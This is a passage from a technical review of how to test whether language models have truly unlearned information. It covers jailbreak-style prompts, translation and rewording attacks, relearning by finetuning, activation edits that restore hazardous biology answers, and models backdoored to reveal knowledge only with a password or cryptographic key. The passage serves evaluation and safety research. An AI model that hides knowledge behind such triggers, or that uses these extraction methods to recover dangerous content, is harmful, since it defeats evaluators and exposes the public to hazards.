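An evaluator can learn more from each question by measuring how close the model came to revealing the answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would make the model produce a target output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They fitted a line to a transformed version of the ten highest probabilities in a small test, then extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. When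 they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

This works when the probability of a forbidden answer rises gradually from one prompt to the next. Model D gives 7351 a probability of exactly zero on every English request, so its English answers offer no trend to extend. A real unlearned network is unlikely to give exact zeros, and a forbidden answer whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million on certain prompts is a useful warning. But a model that never had the knowledge will also give the right answer some small probability by chance, so the evaluator needs to know what is normal for such a model. Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, so the method offers no protection if the model is tested in English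 and then used in a Welsh office.

### Choosing each question in the light of the last

Human testers don't usually draw questions at random. If a model hesitates over a question or gives half an answer, they press harder on that subject. Srivastava proves a separate result for evaluators who choose each question after seeing the answers so far. The construction scatters triggers at random among all possible inputs, so that each input has the same chance ε of being one and the answers to earlier questions don't help to predict where the others are. However clever the evaluator is, m questions then find a trigger with probability at most mε. The stated minimum for the average error is

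(εL/4)(1 − mε).

The share δ drops out of the bound because random scattering puts about as many triggers among real users' inputs as anywhere else. This makes the bound much weaker than the one for random questions. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 questions, it guarantees an error of only 0.000225, and with 1,000 questions it guarantees nothing.

The formula also needs an assumption that Srivastava leaves out. If an automated telephone service could receive only 100 different questions, each with a fixed answer, an evaluator who asked all 100 would know the deployment risk exactly, yet the formula would still give a minimum error of 0.000225. The proof fails here because it assumes that the safe and unsafe models still differ in risk by εL on average after the evaluator's questions have all missed. That difference is zero if the questions cover everything that users will ask.

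The result holds if we add the condition that deployment inputs far outnumber questions and no small group of inputs makes up much of real use. A general chatbot easily meets this condition. The condition may fail for a narrow claim, such as that a model no longer gives a certain woman's phone number when someone asks for it in one of a few dozen obvious ways. An evaluator can and should check all of those ways.

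*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In its setup, an auditor has a list of possible triggers, at most one of which is real, and can choose what to test next but sees only noisy answers. The number of tests needed grows in proportion to the length of the list, and increases further as the real trigger's answers become harder to tell from the others. If the trigger were a four-digit number, there would be 10,000 candidates, and a wrong guess would give no hint about the right one.

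Ordinary unlearning is unlikely to scatter triggers like this. Training a model not to answer one set of questions tends to leave the knowledge reachable through other wordings. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found this for several common methods. Wordings that work will often resemble one another, so finding one helps the evaluator find more. The evaluator can also learn from failed attempts, because a partly correct answer, such as the right decade or the right person's first name, suggests what to try next.

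*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses hints of this kind to search for prompts that make models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The method generates a batch of random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme answers, tries small variations on them and repeats. The fraction of prompts kept in each round also provides an estimate of how rare the final behaviour is among random prompts. If a tenth are kept in each of four rounds, for example, its probability is about one in 10,000. The researchers found severe cases and estimated their probability with as few as 200 questions.

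A search can use the length of each answer to improve its next guess. But if a gate opens only for one exact phrase, every wrong guess gets the same score, and the search does no better than chance. Experiments are needed to find where a particular unlearned model falls between these extremes. Srivastava says that the bounds concern deliberately difficult models and do not show that typical trained models behave this way.

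According to Kaur, a tester who asks 100 questions, each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial and cannot use 100 as the number of trials in the rule of three. A second trial must start again with a different tester or random seed, carrying nothing over. A single good trial can still provide strong evidence. Suppose this kind of adaptive search succeeds against 90% of models that have the hidden knowledge and appears to succeed against 10% of models that don't. A failed search is then nine times as likely if the knowledge is absent. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 random prompts to get equally strong evidence about whether a behaviour's rate is one in 1,000 or half that.

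The evaluator needs evidence for the 90%. Kaur recommends a positive control, which here would be a model that the evaluator knows has the knowledge but doesn't reveal it. But the model under test may suppress its knowledge differently. A campaign that nearly always extracts the knowledge from a model finetuned to say "I don't know" may succeed much less often on one altered by RMU. A failed campaign would then be weaker evidence of removal than the 90% implies. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such control models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed on them.

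### A gate that only a key opens

Srivastava's most extreme case relies on cryptography. Some mathematical functions are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Srivastava imagines a model that uses such a function as its gate and behaves unsafely only when the input contains a valid solution. Whoever holds the key can produce solutions at will. An evaluator without it has to guess, and there are far too many possible guesses for any computer to try. Practically none of the evaluator's questions will therefore be triggers, even though every input in deployment can be one.

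Under these conditions, no evaluator with a realistic amount of computing time can tell the safe model from the unsafe one noticeably better than chance, whether the questions are random or adapted to earlier answers. Unlike with models A and B, a complete list of inputs and outputs would expose the unsafe model, because it would include the triggers, but finding a trigger would take too long.

The result holds only if the evaluator cannot run the gate's function separately from the model. An evaluator who could would choose a solution, compute the puzzle it solves, and submit the two together. The result also requires functions that nobody can reverse without a key, and mathematicians have not proved that such functions exist.

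For hidden knowledge, the rare inputs would be questions that come with a valid password. There is no reason to expect gradient ascent, NPO or RMU to produce such a mechanism by accident, so somebody would have to build it. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) already describes a simpler version, in which unlearned models answer again only when a chosen phrase is present. An evaluator who trusts the developer's account of the unlearning method can therefore reasonably give the cryptographic result little weight, unless someone else could have altered the model before it arrived.

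Deliberate hiding can succeed without cryptography. Yang and Yeung suppressed a model's knowledge but left it intact, and in 12 of 45 test settings the model passed all of their output tests. With other kinds of access, testers can avoid having to search for a trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports finding hidden behaviours by finetuning, without knowing what triggers them.

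### Replacing the search with a probe

Srivastava's last theorem assumes that the evaluator has access to the model's internals. The evaluator uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, to detect whether each input has put the model into its trigger state. The probe's sensitivity is the share of triggers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it does not flag. Srivastava defines the probe's quality, γ, as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than chance.

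An evaluator who knows these error rates can correct for them. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the probe flags 18% of inputs. If no inputs were triggers, it would still flag 10% by mistake. Subtracting that 10% leaves 8%, and dividing 8% by γ (0.8) gives a true trigger rate of 10%.

The theorem concerns the number of inputs needed to estimate deployment risk to within an error t, with a probability of at most η of missing by more. Srivastava finds that it is enough to have

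m ≥ (18 / (γ²t²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number from the test pool. The share ε of triggers in the test pool does not appear in this formula, and the quality of the probe has taken its place. Halving γ makes the required number four times as large. For the 90% probe, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 62,000 inputs of each kind.

This seems to avoid the problem of rare triggers mostly because it assumes that the evaluator has a random sample of real deployment inputs. The problem was hard in the earlier theorems because the evaluator had only a test pool. Anyone with a sample of real inputs can run the model on them and average the scores of its answers. By the same standard inequality Srivastava uses, about 740 inputs would give the same guarantee without a probe.

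The theorem's method of combining the probe with the scores is also faulty. Suppose the same probe is used on a model that reveals a secret on 10% of inputs, with a loss of 1 on those and 0 on the rest. The true risk is 10%, but Srivastava's correction formulas converge to about 1.2%, so collecting more data doesn't fix the error. The formulas are correct when the probe flags exactly half of all inputs, but wrong in most other cases. The correction for the trigger rate alone is valid.

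Rarity also matters again if the evaluator wants to detect a small leak. To detect a behaviour that occurs on one deployment input in 1,000, the tolerated error t must be at most about 0.001, which by the formula requires about 154 million inputs. A probe that wrongly flags 10% of harmless inputs is poorly suited to finding such a rare behaviour. Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here, but γ doesn't show the difference because it adds the two together.

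The evaluator must also know the probe's error rates on the model under test. Measuring the probe's sensitivity requires known triggers, but for a model with hidden knowledge, these are the prompts the evaluator has failed to find. Using the sensitivity measured on another model assumes that knowledge is hidden in the same way in both.

Even a perfect probe of this kind would measure only whether a model discloses what it has stored. Model B has no triggers, so the probe would correctly show that B never enters a trigger state and that its deployment risk is zero, even though the extension, 7351, would still be in the table. A probe for stored knowledge would have to detect the extension while the gate was shut.

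## What have black-box tests of unlearning found?

Real unlearned models seldom have a gate as tight as model B's. Researchers who question them in enough different ways often recover some of the supposedly lost material. A few such answers can refute a claim that the knowledge was removed, but failed attempts to recover it are much weaker evidence that it was. Other researchers have used a model's answers to work out that it had undergone unlearning, and even what it had unlearned.

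### Forgetting scores and leak rates

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 invented authors. They publicised the results in November through Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They finetuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all the invented authors, then tried to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Two of the methods, ICUL and SPUL, add material to each prompt and leave the weights alone. The other four (NPO, its two relatives SimNPO and AltPO, and RMU) change the weights.

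The main measure of forgetting here, forget quality, is the p-value of TOFU's test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models' truth ratios came from the same distribution. A score of 0.999 means the test found no sign of a difference, not that the model forgot 99.9% of the facts. Two authors provide only 40 questions, so the test can miss a fairly large difference. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO also scored at least 0.94 with 20 authors and 400 questions, which is stronger evidence, while ICUL and SPUL scored below 0.01.

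Gupta and colleagues then attacked the versions of the four finetuned models that had unlearned two authors. Following *REBEL* (2026), they had a second language model write the prompts and revise those that failed. The eight kinds of prompt included role-play, appeals to authority, hypothetical framings, multiple choice and nearly plain questions. A third model, trained on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it revealed. The attack success rate is the share of the 320 replies (40 questions in eight forms) that scored above 0.2.

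| Model | Forget quality | Attack success, all prompts | Attack success, nearly plain questions | Attack success, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

By this measure, unlearning barely helped. The attack success rate of 75% means that 240 of the 320 replies crossed the threshold, not that an attacker has a 75% chance of exposing a given fact. Those replies could come from 30 questions that leak in all eight forms, which would leave ten facts safe. They could also come from all 40 questions leaking in six forms each, in which case an attacker who tried all eight forms would expose all 40 facts. The rate also depends on how many retries the attacking model is allowed.

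A score above the threshold doesn't always mean the model revealed a fact, either. One question asked what an author's parents did for a living. The right answer was a florist and a game developer, but the SimNPO model replied that they were an architect and a journalist. The judging model scored this reply 0.739. One of the researchers marked ten replies by hand, without seeing the scores, and reached the same verdict as the judging model on seven. Two of the other three were wrong answers that had been counted as leaks, and the third was a real disclosure that scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

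Gupta and colleagues also point out that the judge's scores closely track word overlap with the right answer (a correlation of 0.924). This is weak support for the judge's scores, because word overlap has the same flaw. For example, the reply about the architect and the journalist shares 11 of the right answer's 14 words, in the same order.

The most important missing result is the attack success rate for a model that was never trained on the authors. Such a model could guess some answers, because one question asks where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born (Kuwait City) and another asks his gender. Lenient marking would also raise its score. If it scored 60%, for example, only 27.5 points of the original model's 87.5% would come from learning, and NPO would have removed more than half of those points.

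Some individual replies are still very strong evidence that information remained. The AltPO model correctly stated that the same invented author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. The NPO model reproduced, almost word for word, a long sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's sociological expertise shaped another author's style. A model without that information would almost never produce that sentence by chance. So neither method removed everything about the two authors, whatever the true leak rate is.

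The high rates for nearly plain questions suggest that clever prompting explains only part of the difference between the two measures. Forget quality depends on the probabilities a model gives to prepared answers, while the attack success rate depends on what it writes. Papers also define a successful attack differently, so their success rates are not comparable. *BLADE* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, counts an attack as successful only if the reply's word overlap with the right answer is at least about 0.5.

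### Why the leak rate fell in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any attack wording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies, about 3%, counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

This doesn't show that the facts are safer in other languages. The questions were plain and the scoring was different, with a leak now meaning a word overlap above 0.3. Gupta and colleagues checked the questions by translating them back into English, but they don't describe doing this for the replies. If they compared Hindi replies with English answers, even a perfect reply would share almost no words with the right answer. The results fit this explanation, because all four methods had exactly the same leak rate in six of the seven languages, which would be odd if the rate mainly reflected how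 well each method worked.

They also don't report the original model's leak rate in these languages. That model learned about the authors from English text, so it may have answered poorly in Hindi even before unlearning. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the low rate is due to unlearning.

### Changing the form of the question

Translation was one of the most effective techniques in an earlier study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024). Doshi and Cooper Stickland tested RMU and LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent, on two open models. They translated questions, reworded them (as a poem, for example, or without technical terms), or put a few answered questions on another subject first. The largest reported increase in accuracy, 1,750%, came from an LLMU model whose score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing.

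The model scored low because it hardly ever gave a usable answer. It was right on 51% of the questions it answered, so it must have answered only about 2% of the total. After translation it answered about 38% and got 47% of those right, which matches the original model's accuracy, so much of the knowledge behind its answers was apparently intact. On WMDP's biology questions, the score for the same method and model rose from 3.0% to 37.4%, compared with 71% before unlearning. Doshi and Cooper Stickland chose the best result from a long list of techniques, which exaggerates the effect a little, but luck cannot explain 37% on 1,273 questions.

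By contrast, one RMU model improved on the biology questions after translation mostly by answering more of them. Its score doubled from 14.6% to 29.3%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 39% to 32%.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, argue that answer format explains many such recoveries. They tested eight methods on the biology questions and scored each badly formatted reply as a guess (25%) rather than as wrong. They also checked which of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability. With this scoring, rewording the questions made little difference to seven of the methods. The exception was ELM, whose score rose from about 30% to 57.3% when irrelevant text in another language came before the question. The original model scored 66.5%, so ELM had left most of the knowledge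 in place.

Four of the seven resistant methods also lowered the models' general-knowledge scores, and Jang and colleagues suggest that this wider damage may explain some of the resistance. They describe RMU as removing knowledge robustly, but they showed only that a short list of rewordings failed to recover it. In Gupta and colleagues' test, RMU leaked more than the other three methods. The two results can both be right, since one test used multiple-choice questions about biology that the model learned in its original training, and the other used mostly open questions about authors that the model learned about in a brief finetuning.

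The form of a question affects the result of a test partly because developers train models to unlearn facts in one particular form. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) showed this by measuring how much unlearning reduced the probability of the right answer to questions about famous people. Training the model to reply "I don't know" to direct questions reduced the probability by 58% on direct questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent on ordinary text reduced it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank questions and 20% on multiple-choice questions.

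Ye and colleagues explain the drop for gradient ascent using Stephen King's year of birth. Training can make the model less likely to write "1947" in a sentence about King without making it less likely to answer "A" when that letter stands for 1947 in a multiple-choice question. Sun and colleagues' obfuscated model also showed more knowledge on multiple-choice questions than in its open answers. In Gupta and colleagues' test, however, multiple choice produced the fewest leaks. This may be because their judge compares each reply with a full-sentence answer, which a multiple-choice reply may not resemble.

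As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose editing the weights directly so that the model treats one person as another. For example, it would answer questions about King with facts about Donald Trump. In their tests, this worked much better across different forms of question. But the edit could have only redirected King's name to other facts, leaving the facts about King in the weights.

### Testing related material

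A model may do badly on the forget set but well on text that draws on it. *The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has to unlearn a fantasy novel for copyright reasons and might be expected to get worse at the novel's fan fiction too. When Jia and colleagues used NPO to make a model unlearn one novel, a common metric tended to classify fan-fiction sentences as "not unlearned" if the model represented them very differently from sentences in the novel.

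They then built a general test by finetuning the original model on the forget set and looking for new sentences that this made more probable, which suggests that the model could learn something about them from the forget set. They kept only the sentences that the model represented very differently from those in the forget set. They used NPO and RMU to unlearn three subjects from each of three models, and scored the 18 resulting models with seven metrics. In 61.1% of cases, the average scores for the new sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation. Most of these differences suggested that the model had unlearned the new sentences less well. The test is only partly black-box, because creating the sentences and computing some of the metrics require the weights.

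These results show that success on the forget set doesn't guarantee success on related text. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose of unlearning. Jia and colleagues distinguish between making a model behave as if it had never trained on certain data and erasing everything it could have derived from that data. A model retrained without the novel might still write passable fan fiction because it was trained on other fantasy novels. Jia and colleagues judged retraining too expensive to include as a comparison, so their results don't show how much of the remaining ability came from the forget set.

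### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning can also damage knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) generated questions that the original models could answer. The unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to up to 98.7% of them. An outsider can use side effects like this to tell that a model has undergone unlearning.

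Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained a classifier to tell original models from unlearned ones. It was right more than 90% of the time, even when the prompts were unrelated to the forgotten subject. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The classifier could work from the text of the replies alone, though the traces were clearer in the activations just before the model assigns probabilities to words. A classifier trained to spot RMU in one model also worked on others.

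Some researchers have also identified what a model unlearned. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 258 models and four unlearning methods. They could tell with up to 99% accuracy whether an example belonged to the forget set, and they stress that this may be possible even when nobody can retrieve the forgotten answer.

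In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the forgotten questions from text replies alone. Their attacker knows some questions the model should still answer, recombines the names and question patterns in them, and concentrates on combinations the model refuses. When a model had unlearned questions about one person, or one pair of companies or people, the attack always identified the target. On average, it recovered 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the benchmark. However, 32% to 42% of the questions it produced were false alarms, because models also refused related questions outside the forget set.

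A refusal can be harmful even if the answer stays secret. Au and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment. If it refuses only when a question mentions both, the refusal reveals the link. In one test, models unlearned with NPO gave replies that shared no words with the right answers, yet the attack recovered 96.1% of the questions. A standard test of whether the model still gives the answers would have missed this leak.

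None of these traces shows whether the weights still hold the knowledge. Suppose two developers train their models to answer "unknown" when anyone asks for Cleo's extension, but only one first deletes the extension from the weights. Both models refuse in the same conspicuous way, so a detector will correctly flag both as unlearned. To tell them apart, a classifier would need examples of models with and without the stored extension, labelled by someone who already knew which were which. Chen and colleagues' classifier learned only to tell original models from unlearned ones.

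Information can leak even after complete erasure. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that extracts deleted data after a developer has retrained a model from scratch without it. The attacker needs output probabilities from both the old model and the new one. Because only the old model was trained on the data, comparing the two helps the attacker find what changed.

A trace can, however, refute the claim that an unlearned model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, if it distinguishes the unlearned model from such retrained models. A trace that only distinguishes the unlearned model from the original doesn't refute the claim, because a properly retrained model should differ from the original too.

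## What does finetuning reveal?

Finetuning a model lets an evaluator see how it answers after a little more training, which its existing answers can't show. In a relearning test, the evaluator finetunes an unlearned model and checks whether, and how fast, the lost knowledge returns. If it returns, the finetuning may have uncovered knowledge still in the weights, or it may have taught the model afresh. Li and colleagues could not tell which had happened when their unlearned Mistral model recovered its cybersecurity score, because they had finetuned it on the texts it was meant to forget.

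The speed at which an unlearned model regains a subject during finetuning can help show whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, but only if there is a baseline. If the model regains the subject after 50 steps, the evaluator needs to know how many steps a model never trained on the subject would have taken. Training such a model is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives.

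### Asking about facts that the finetuning left out

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed finetuning on one set of facts and testing on another. The evaluator takes facts that the model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, and splits them at random into two sets, T and V. The developer applies the unlearning method to both. The evaluator then finetunes the model on T and asks about V. If the model answers correctly, it can't have learned the answers from T, so they must still have been in the weights. The test works if the method suppressed both sets in the same way, because finetuning on T then lifts the suppression of V too.

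Their definition of removal depends on what would have happened if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949, and that a developer in that world trained a model and applied the same unlearning. If the date is really gone, nobody could tell from the weights of the two unlearned models which world each came from. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

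where θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the right answer, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much someone could learn about Y from U(θ). High accuracy on V shows that this quantity is above zero. Low accuracy suggests that it is small, without proving it.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B on four collections of facts: the years of historical events, MMLU questions, a filtered version of WMDP, and randomly generated birth years for invented people. To unlearn the facts, they used RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They then finetuned each unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. Every unlearned model scored more than 88% of what the original model scored after the same finetuning.

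This 88% is a ratio of two accuracies rather than a share of facts, and guessing raises it. If the original model scored 70% on four-choice questions, a model with none of the knowledge would score about 25% by guessing, for a "recovery rate" of 36%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is 81% of the original model's margin over guessing. Most of the knowledge would still have survived, but somewhat less than 88%.

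They also checked that the test could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the invented birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change, then unlearned some of them while allowing only the second half to change. The unlearning therefore left the facts intact in the first half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 32%, and finetuning on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 92%. This is a positive control of the kind Kaur recommends, although knowledge hidden in this artificial way may be easier to recover than other hidden knowledge.

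The design depends on V being impossible to infer from T. For the invented birthdays, Deeb and Roger tested this by finetuning a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, not far above guessing, and picking the best of several runs would raise the figure slightly. They had no such model for the real facts. They filtered WMDP to remove near-duplicates and questions that required a skill, which left 785 of 3,260 questions, but some of these may still be related. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill teaches the rest.

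### Subtracting what the finetuning teaches

A never-learned reference, meaning a comparison model trained in the same way but without the forget set, makes it possible to measure how much the finetuning teaches. Building one is a problem of its own. Given one, the estimand of a relearning test can be written as a difference:

R = A(unlearned model after finetuning on T) − A(never-learned model after finetuning on T),

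where A is accuracy on V, the facts that the finetuning left out. Both models must get the same examples, the same number of steps and the same settings. If the weights no longer help the model to recover the facts, R is zero. If R is positive, the unlearned model still had something that the finetuning did not supply.

The following numbers are invented. Two developers each unlearn a different subject, and an evaluator tests each model with 1,000 four-choice questions from V.

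| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model before finetuning | 26% | 26% |
| Unlearned model after finetuning | 60% | 45% |
| Never-learned model after the same finetuning | 58% | 27% |
| Difference, R | 2 points | 18 points |

Finetuning gives stronger evidence of surviving knowledge in Q than in P, even though P gained 34 points and Q gained 19. After the same finetuning, a model that never learned P's subject comes within two points of P, perhaps because the right answers on that test have a recognisable style. That difference is within the margin of error. Finetuning taught a model that never learned Q's subject almost nothing about it, so most of Q's gain came from what was already in its weights.

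The small difference for P doesn't prove that its knowledge is gone. If the finetuning alone teaches a model to answer most of the questions, hidden knowledge can't raise its score as much. The evaluator should therefore test P again with questions whose answers are harder to guess.

The formula compares scores after finetuning instead of gains because unlearned models start at different accuracies. A model that rises from 25% to 60% gains more than one that rises from 40% to 60%, but both end at the same accuracy. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes this point and compares methods at stages of unlearning where their accuracy on the forget set is nearly identical.

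Researchers have already measured this kind of difference in image classifiers, which take much less compute to retrain. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) took models that had unlearned one category of image and adjusted only the final layer, using artificial data points instead of pictures. Several unlearning methods left the category easy to recover. But a model that is good at telling images apart can also easily learn a category it has never seen. When Dehghani and colleagues subtracted the score of a model retrained without the category, only some of the methods still showed excess recovery.

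### How little it takes

Some relearning tests use so little data that finetuning is unlikely to have taught the model the answers, even without a reference model for comparison. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the same Zephyr model that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU. The unlearned model scored 29.9% on the biology questions, compared with 64.4% for the original. After finetuning on ten examples from a retain set, it scored 61.6%. That is about 400 more correct answers, far more than ten examples could contain.

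Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated, but they describe a retain set as covering neighbouring material, such as general biology. RMU had also damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, so part of the gain may come from repairing that damage, which would help the model rule out wrong options. Even then, the unlearning would still have left a great deal in place. A model unlearned with NPO recovered less, reaching 52.7%, but it had also lost more of its general ability. A third model, trained only to refuse the questions, reached 57.0%.

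They also recovered the knowledge without changing any weights. On hazardous questions, they averaged the difference between the original model's activations and the unlearned model's at each layer, then removed the resulting direction from that layer's activations while the model was running. The RMU model's score rose to 64.7%, level with the original's. This fits how RMU works, since it pushes activations in a fixed direction. Removing the same directions for every question is also very unlikely to have given the model hundreds of separate answers. The method worked less well on NPO, whose score reached 45.1%.

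Other researchers have finetuned models on public text that doesn't contain the answers, a method they call benign relearning. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) wrote general passages based on public articles and finetuned unlearned Zephyr models on them. They then asked the models open questions, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The average was 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 6.2 after finetuning, slightly above the original model's 5.92. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear because GPT-4 rated how relevant and useful each reply was, and finetuning could have raised the ratings partly by getting the model to write sensible sentences again.

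A smaller experiment by the same group shows more clearly how the knowledge can return. They taught a model to recite lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair. Next they finetuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony" and never included "Mark". The model then produced the pair in every test if the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, in 23% of tests if it had occurred three times, and in none if it had occurred once. The last result shows that the finetuning passages alone do not teach the pair. Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning made each name less likely but left the link between them intact.

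*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that when finetuning restores knowledge, the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. Earlier tests had suggested that related text restores the most, but the paper points out two problems with an earlier benchmark. It compared finetuning sets of different sizes, so some models received more training steps than others, and it measured recovery at one fixed moment, although recovery often peaks earlier. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues used equal numbers of steps and compared each model's best result, the advantage of related text largely disappeared. On a Harry Potter test, even meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as passages about Harry Potter.

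They then made models forget ten of TOFU's invented authors and tried to recover the authors' full names by finetuning on each of two sets. The first contained other questions about the same authors, with their names in the text. The second asked for the full names of different authors. The second set consistently recovered more names, and when unlearning had used 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first recovered none. A question about another author's name can't teach a model that someone born in Kuwait City on a certain date is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the names must still have been in the model. An evaluator who had tried only the first set would have missed them. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover.

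The best result from each run is usually a little too high, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. The evaluator can correct for this by also taking the best result from each of the never-learned reference's runs.

### Can the test itself supply the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many relearning tests don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Their main experiment used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known TOFU's invented authors. Finetuning it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors significantly raised its accuracy on questions about others. The model had no knowledge of them to recover, so the finetuning must have taught it some pattern that the questions had in common. The same rise in an unlearned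 model would look like recovered knowledge.

One such pattern may be answer length. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at the WMDP cybersecurity questions on which finetuning had raised accuracy. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of them, compared with 14% of the other questions. A model can learn to prefer long answers without learning or remembering anything about cybersecurity.

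Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues used a computer search to find a string of 100 word fragments that raised the RMU model's score to 53.9% when placed before each question. A string of that length can carry about 1,500 bits, and Feng and colleagues estimate that about 1,430 bits could encode the answers to 55% of the questions. In principle, the prompt could therefore have contained the answers.

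This shows how much information the string could hold, not how much the search put there. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. Feng and colleagues also took a copy of an ordinary model, one that had memorised the whole test, and optimised a string on it. That string raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that prompts can inject knowledge. But the ordinary model already had some knowledge of biology, and the string may have helped it use that knowledge or pick the option that looked more plausible.

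Feng and colleagues' third objection is that the result depends on the format. After finetuning, unlearned models scored nearly as well as the original when the evaluator checked only the most probable answer letter. They scored much lower, especially after NPO, when the evaluator compared the probabilities of the full answers. Relearning also tended to need fewer examples when the examples had the same format as the unlearning data. Tests can therefore underestimate as well as overestimate how much knowledge a model retains. Feng and colleagues recommend testing several formats and stating an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the test may add.

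These objections weaken any relearning result that has no control, particularly on TOFU and on multiple-choice questions. Relearning tests can still be useful, because an evaluator can run the Phi-1.5 experiment alongside them as the missing control and subtract its result. On Deeb and Roger's birthdays, for example, the model with hidden knowledge scored 92% and the model that never had it scored 31%, which leaves about 61 points that the finetuning cannot explain. The criticism also has less force when recovery takes only a few examples or when the answer is an exact name. Feng and colleagues cite such a case, but they make it look slightly stronger than it was by attributing the RMU model's score of 62.4% to five retain-set examples. Łucki and colleagues got that score with five forget-set examples, and got 61.6% with ten retain-set examples.

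### Unlearning that resists finetuning

Developers have responded with methods designed to withstand relearning tests, and one of them shows that a test's result can depend on which part of the forget set it checks. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, divide the forget set into groups, such as A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearn all three. They think each stage adds a separate block on the knowledge. In their tests on Zephyr with RMU, finetuning on B brought back C but not A.

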